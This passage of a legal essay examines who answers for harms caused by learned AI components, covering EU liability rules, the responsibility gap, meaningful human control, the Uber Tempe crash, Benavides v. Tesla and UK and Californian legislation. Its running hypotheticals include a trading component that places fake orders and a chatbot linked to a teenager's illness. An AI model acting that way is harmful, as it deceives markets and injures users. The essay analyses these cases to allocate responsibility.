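The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) goes further by changing what a claimant must prove. It updates the rules on product liability and explicitly treats software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market from that date. A directive alone does not give an injured person a claim against a private company, so anyone injured in a state that misses the deadline will depend on existing national law until the legislature acts.

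The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps with each disputed step. Once the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present that evidence in an understandable form. The court then applies several presumptions, which the company may rebut.

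| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence. | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage. | A defect |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect. | The causal link |
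| Proof is excessively difficult, often because the technology is complex, but a defect or causal link is likely. | The defect, the causal link or both |

These rules would remove most of the difficulty in the stroller case. A cleaning robot that runs into a stationary stroller has obviously malfunctioned, so the court would presume a defect. Failing to detect obstacles typically leads to collisions, so the court would also presume that the defect caused the harm. The family would not have to identify the faulty component, because the robot's manufacturer is liable for the components it builds in. The manufacturer could still win by using its logs to show that the stroller had rolled into the robot.

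The last presumption in the table matters most for opaque components, but its effect depends on what "likely" means. If it means more than 50 percent, the presumption adds little in countries where that is already the standard of proof. It adds much more in countries such as Germany, where a judge must normally be convinced of a fact. A victim who shows a 60 percent probability of causation might lose there under the ordinary rules but win with the presumption. It is less clear whether 40 percent could ever count as likely.

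The disclosure rule also has a gap. It applies only to evidence the company has, so a company that never kept logs may have nothing to disclose. The court could still presume a defect if a mandatory safety rule required those logs and was meant to protect against that kind of harm. Otherwise, the English approach in *Keefe* may be more effective, since it covers records the defendant should have made.

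The directive also keeps the defence that Lerch discusses, which covers defects that no one could have discovered with the available science and technology. Member states may limit this defence, but where it remains, the developer of an opaque component could use it for behaviour that no known test would have revealed.

The directive would not help the cooperative. It protects only natural persons, and only against death, injury, loss of personal data files, and damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to connect fault to an AI system's output. It would have covered businesses and financial losses where national law already allowed such claims.

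Under that proposal, a claimant would have had to prove that the defendant breached a duty intended to prevent the damage, that the breach probably influenced the output, and that the output caused the damage. The court would then have presumed a causal link between the breach and the output, unless the defendant rebutted it. For systems not classed as high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought the link excessively difficult to prove. In the wheat case, the cooperative would not have had to prove exactly how a missing test or penalty led to the fake orders. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, which left fault claims to national law.

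### Whether a presumption finds the cause

A presumption can bring out facts that one side is hiding or has not looked for. If the robot's manufacturer knows that it will lose the case without logs, it has a reason to keep them. It can also afford experiments that a family cannot. This weakens Bathaee's objection that reversing the burden only gives the defendant the same unanswerable question. A developer may be no better able than the claimant to explain what its weights mean, but it has the training data, the old versions and the computers. If it believes that a missing penalty made no difference, it can retrain the component with the penalty and show the court the result.

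Bathaee's objection is right when no experiment could settle what caused the harm, or when any useful experiment would cost too much. The presumption of causation then determines who pays, but nobody learns the cause. Suppose 100 people bring claims against one developer, a defect caused 60 of their injuries, and nobody can tell which 60. If the claimants must prove causation to near certainty, all 100 lose, including the 60 injured by the defect. If the law presumes causation and the developer cannot rebut it, all 100 win, including the 40 whose injuries had another cause.

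There are still reasons to prefer the second rule. The developer chose to sell a component whose failures nobody can trace. The developer can also spread the cost through its prices, and reduce it by making the component easier to investigate. But a developer that pays for harm it did not cause may withdraw a useful product, which is Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability. The case for the presumption is also much weaker in criminal law, where presuming that somebody's decision caused a death could send that person to prison.

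### Dividing the loss without finding the cause

When several companies could have caused a harm, the law can divide the cost among them. The best-known example is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1980. The claimant's mother had taken DES, a drug given to pregnant women, and the claimant later developed tumours. Many companies had made the drug from the same formula, and the claimant could not identify the maker of her mother's tablets. The court allowed her to recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market, unless the manufacturer proved that it could not have made the tablets.

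Market share was a reasonable measure because the tablets were equally dangerous, but learned components usually differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose three developers have 50, 30 and 20 percent of a market, and the smallest developer's component fails ten times as often as the others. Multiplying each share by its relative failure rate gives 50, 30 and 200. The smallest developer is responsible for 200/280, or 71 percent, of the risk, but it would bear only 20 percent of the damages if liability were divided by market share. A fair division requires failure rates, which are often unknown.

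The approach also solves the problem of identifying which company was responsible, but victims of learned components usually know that. The cooperative would know from the exchange's records which firm placed the orders, and Sewell's mother knew which app he had used, but neither could easily prove which decision had caused the harm. Where a defective product injures someone, the European directive deals with this by making every liable company answerable for the whole loss, so the victim can collect from any of them. The companies can then settle Hilbert's question of apportionment among themselves.

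A compensation fund avoids even that question. The directive allows member states to use such funds, preferably funded without public money, when no company is liable or the liable ones are insolvent. If a component causes five injuries per million uses and each costs $100,000, a levy of 50 cents per use would compensate everyone injured. Nobody would need to prove a defect or find the decision behind it. To preserve the incentive to improve, the levy could depend on each developer's injury record. A developer that cut its rate to two injuries per million uses would then pay 20 cents per use.

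Even with a compensation fund, someone would still have to establish that the component contributed to the harm. That is easy when a robot hits a stroller, but much harder when a teenager becomes ill after months of conversation with a chatbot. If the fund paid in every such case, it would compensate some people for illnesses they would have had anyway. Requiring proof would bring back the dispute the fund was meant to avoid.

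## Does control settle who is responsible?

A compensation fund can pay victims without deciding whether anyone deserves blame. But people usually assume that nobody should be blamed for what they could not control. If the brakes of a well-maintained car fail without warning, few people would blame the driver for the crash. A company can appeal to the same principle when its component does something that nobody intended or predicted.

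### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, turned the principle into an argument that learning machines will cause harms for which nobody is responsible. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does only if they can predict and control its behaviour.
2. If the machine learns, they cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do.
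3. They are therefore neither morally responsible nor liable for what it does.
4. Giving up such machines is not a realistic option.
5. Society therefore faces a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

The first premise is too strong as a statement of law. An employer pays for an employee's mistakes, and the keeper of a dangerous animal pays for the harm it does, even if neither could have predicted the event. So even if the argument shows that nobody deserves blame, someone may still have to pay for the harm.

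The argument also infers too quickly that people cannot control what they cannot predict. A sailor cannot predict the gusts but can still hold a course by correcting for each one. Similarly, the monitor on the warehouse cart prevents collisions without predicting what speed the learned component will choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises Matthias's claim as the view that the less people can directly control or intervene in a machine's behaviour, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. This version, based on control rather than prediction, is more plausible and allows for degrees of responsibility.

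One reply is that a company controls its decision to release a machine, even if it cannot control the machine itself. A drunk driver may be unable to steer at the moment of the crash, but we blame him for deciding to drive. This reply works only if the danger was apparent when the decision was made. Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic component thoroughly, introduces it because it saves lives, and loses one patient to an error nobody could have anticipated. The hospital controlled the decision and decided well, so nobody deserves blame. In a sense this is a responsibility gap, but the same gap exists after any accident that is nobody's fault.

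Another reply is that responsibility can come with a role. A ship's captain answers for a grounding that happens while he is asleep, because he accepted command. Answering for it may mean explaining what went wrong, putting it right and perhaps paying, without admitting personal guilt. The reply is convincing when the role carries real power over the outcome, as a captain's does. But a company could create a role with very little power and let whoever holds it take the blame.

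### Meaningful human control

In debates about autonomous weapons, many people demanded "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two conditions a system must meet and suggested they could also apply to self-driving cars.

The tracking condition is that the system should respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition is that someone must always be able to trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. On their account, that human must not just be named on an organisation chart but be in a position to understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

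This kind of control differs from controllability in engineering. A lift that refuses to move while its doors are open can meet both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions with nobody at the controls. It responds to the reason for the rule, that people might fall, and an engineer who understood that reason designed it. The wheat component fails the tracking condition even though the firm could disconnect it at any time, because nothing in it responded to the fact that fake orders deceive people. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* compares the two ideas for cars that switch between human and automated driving, such as Teslas with Autopilot.

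### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person in the car, was there to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

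| Seconds before impact | The driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| **6** | It has not yet detected Herzberg. | She looks down towards the centre console. |
| **5.6** | It detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle. | She is still looking down. |
| **5.2 to 2.7** | It switches several times between "vehicle" and "other". | She is still looking down. |
| **2.6** | It classifies Herzberg as a bicycle. | She is still looking down. |
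| **1.5** | It sees an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it. | She is still looking down. |
| **1.2** | It predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second. | She looks up about 0.2 seconds later. |
| **0.2** | It sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown. | She is looking at the road. |
| **0.02** | It disengages. | She turns the wheel, at 39 mph. |

Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded the record of Herzberg's movements, so it could not work out that she was crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them and the operators routinely encountered them.

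Several of Uber's other decisions mattered. Its engineers suppressed braking for a second because they worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and the system did not warn the operator when that second began. The system also would not brake hard if doing so would make a collision less severe but not prevent it. Uber switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

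Uber had originally put two employees in each car. In autumn 2017 it combined their jobs, which let it run more cars. A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the others, so it can hardly have expected operators to always watch the road.

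### Whether the operator had control

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds in which to notice Herzberg and start to respond. During that time, Vasquez had control in the engineering sense, because an input was available to her that would have prevented the collision. She had lost it by the time she looked up. The car was then travelling at about 19 metres per second, and police had determined that it could slow at about 9 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance was therefore

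*v*²/(2*a*) = 19²/18 ≈ 20 metres,

but Herzberg was only about 18 metres away. Even with no reaction time, Vasquez could not have stopped.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the *Arizona State Law Journal*, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in Vasquez's position to respond instantly. That expectation is unreasonable, but she would have had more time to respond if she had been watching the road. She was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break.

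It is also unreasonable to expect people to watch a machine closely when they rarely have to intervene. According to the NTSB, research consistently finds that "humans are very poor at this task", and they do worse as the machine becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. An engineer designing the whole system would have treated her attention as something to control. Uber could observe it through the camera and influence it through alerts and a second employee. After the crash, Uber introduced the alerts and the second employee, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and stopped suppressing its own.

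The car failed the tracking condition, because Uber's staff had good reason to protect people who cross outside a crosswalk and the system could not respond to that reason. It is less clear whether the tracing condition was met, because many human decisions contributed to the death and it is hard to identify one person who understood how they combined. The engineers knew about the suppressed braking, while supervisors knew about the phones. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager, so its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, did that job too. A company can therefore fail the tracing condition by dividing up what its employees know. Putting a car on public roads without proper control over it is itself a reason to blame the company, so this failure does not leave a responsibility gap.

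### Who answered for Herzberg's death

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. The NTSB does not determine legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages.

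Uber settled with Herzberg's family within eleven days, on undisclosed terms (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*). A year later, a prosecutor from another county reviewed the evidence because the local office had worked with Uber. In a one-page letter, the prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part and did not explain why (Polk, 2019).

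Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The authorities said she had been streaming a television show on a phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at her work phone, at a messaging program Uber employees used. They also argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car alone.

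### The nearest human

Vasquez, the only person convicted of a crime, had the least power over the design of the test. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, found the same pattern in several well-known accidents involving automated systems. She calls a person a moral crumple zone when they absorb the blame for a system over which they had only limited control, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An *Observer* column, *Moral crumple zones*, groups Vasquez with the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France aircraft, and quotes Elish's point that this protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

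US aviation rules make airline pilots legally responsible for an entire flight, even though software controls a modern aircraft for most of it (Slate, *Why do blame humans when automation fails?*, 2016).

Vasquez is an imperfect example, because she had a few seconds in which she could have acted and gave them up. The argument would be much stronger for an operator who watched the road faithfully but could not see Herzberg in the dark, and who learned of the danger from the alert 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than four metres away. That operator would not really have been in control, and a court could establish this by asking what she could have done with the warning she received. The same question would improve Bathaee's scheme, which relaxes the legal tests as human supervision decreases, because the Tempe car was supervised on paper the whole time.

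Elish's argument also does not require excusing the operator. Vasquez's fault did not reduce Uber's, and a prosecutor could in principle have charged both. Civil juries often have to divide a fixed amount of blame between defendants, but criminal courts do not.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he had bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked SUV and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it with her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo survived with severe injuries. He and the Benavides family settled with McGee and also sued Tesla, which argued that McGee alone was to blame and that the car had no defect.

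In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. According to CBT News, Tesla owed compensation of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. If the $42.6 million in compensation was Tesla's 33 percent share, the jury valued the whole loss at about $129 million.

McGee could steer and brake, and had a clear duty to do so, so in the ordinary sense he had more control than anyone else. But Tesla decided where Autopilot would work and how the car would respond to a driver who stopped paying attention. In their own safety ratings, carmakers class a fault as less controllable when the driver has stopped watching, so a manufacturer cannot assume the driver is alert just because its manual requires it. The verdict is consistent with the view that a company can be at fault for relying on a person it should have expected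 to fail sometimes.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, saying the evidence more than supported it (Jenkins, 2026, *US judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*). Tesla's appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber and other business groups have asked the appeals court to reject what they describe as a new duty to fit non-standard features.

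Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But the driver's greater responsibility does not rule out punitive damages against Tesla, because these depend on how badly a defendant behaved, not on its percentage of the fault. If a landlord knowingly locks a fire exit and a tenant's cigarette starts a fire, a jury might hold the tenant mostly responsible for the deaths and still think the landlord deserves punishment. Whether Tesla behaved badly enough is a separate question for the appeal.

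The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia made a narrower argument, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng, 2026). If the verdict stands, they want the court to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, which they say Florida law requires. That limit would be about $128 million if it were based on Tesla's share of the compensation, well below the punitive award, but about $387 million if it were based on the whole loss, which would not reduce the award.

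### A law that moves responsibility out of the driver's seat

A legislature can avoid some of these disputes by deciding in advance who answers for a vehicle. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires each vehicle that the government has authorised as self-driving to have an authorised self-driving entity, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* explains that this entity can be the manufacturer, the developer or a partnership of the two.

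While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the seat is a "user-in-charge", meaning they are in a position to take control but are not exercising it. In general, they commit no offence if the car drives badly. This immunity does not cover their own condition or qualifications, so being drunk or unlicensed can still be an offence. It can also cover the period after they take over, but not if the offence also results from their driving worse than a careful and competent driver would.

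Vehicles that need nobody in the seat must also have a licensed operator to oversee them. Compensation is handled separately. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* notes that an earlier Act from 2018 already required insurers to compensate victims of accidents involving automated vehicles. Victims can therefore be paid before anyone decides whether the company or the person in the seat was at fault.

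The Act would not have protected Vasquez or McGee, because both had to watch the road and the immunity is for people who do not have to. The Act maintains this distinction partly by making it an offence to market driver assistance misleadingly as self-driving.

Handovers will be harder to deal with, because a driver may need about ten seconds to refocus. A user-in-charge who has been reading a book, as the immunity allows, could end up in Vasquez's position if the car gave only two seconds' warning. Much therefore depends on how long a warning the government requires. The Act is not yet fully in force, and Carrilho reports in a September 2026 summary that the government is aiming for 2027.

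### A law that removes one defence

California has taken a more limited approach. AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to civil claims against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, these defendants may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", so a company cannot use Matthias's conclusion as a defence.

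The law does not specify who is responsible, though. It expressly allows defendants to offer any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability or comparative fault (how much of the blame belongs to others). According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, senators amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available.

If the wheat case came before a Californian court, the firm could not say that the component had acted on its own. But it could still argue that:

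- no reasonable firm would have foreseen a loss of that kind;
- the price would have fallen that afternoon anyway;
- the developer should bear most of the loss because it trained the component badly.

The cooperative would still have to prove its case. The first of these arguments might rest on much the same evidence as the defence that AB 316 prohibits. For example, an engineer for the developer could testify that nobody had told the component to place fake orders or expected it to. The judge would have to decide whether that testimony was about autonomy or foreseeability.

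The case is harder if the developer argues that the component's behaviour was an intervening cause. The law preserves arguments about causation, but this one amounts to the prohibited defence that the component caused the harm autonomously. The wording suggests that the argument should fail, because the law preserves any "other" defence, which implies one different from the prohibited defence. Some courts may read it differently.

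AB 316 probably matters most when a careless company hopes to distract the jury by pointing to its system's independence. A careful company can still win by showing that it took care, so the law makes little difference to it. The law does not apply to criminal trials.

### Where control and responsibility come apart

People can have control without being at fault. A carmaker could limit every car to 20 mph, which would prevent many deaths, but no court would call the carmaker negligent for allowing higher speeds. Likewise, the wheat firm could have blocked every large order, but if it had tested the component carefully and found no sign of danger, it would not have breached its duty by letting those orders through.

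It is also common for a party to be at fault for harm it could not have stopped at the time. Nobody at Uber's offices could have done anything in the 5.6 seconds after the car detected Herzberg, and nobody at the trading firm could have reached the button within a second. Both companies could still be at fault for what they did months earlier. An engineer assessing controllability starts from the present state and works out which outcomes are still reachable, whereas a court can consider any earlier time when the defendant could have taken a precaution, such as the day Uber removed the second employee.

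Some parties have to pay for harm even though they had no control and were not at fault. For example, a British insurer that compensates the victim of a self-driving car did not design or drive the car. This is fair enough, because the insurer charged a premium for taking the risk, and paying carries no stigma.

Control does limit when a court can fairly blame someone. A person is careless only if they failed to do something that they could have done and had reason to do at the time. A company usually has that chance during design, testing and deployment, when it still has many options. A safety operator has far fewer options, and the company largely determines what they are. If it warns her 0.2 seconds before impact, she can do nothing useful. But if she has several seconds, a clear view and a rule against using her phone, she can fairly share the blame.
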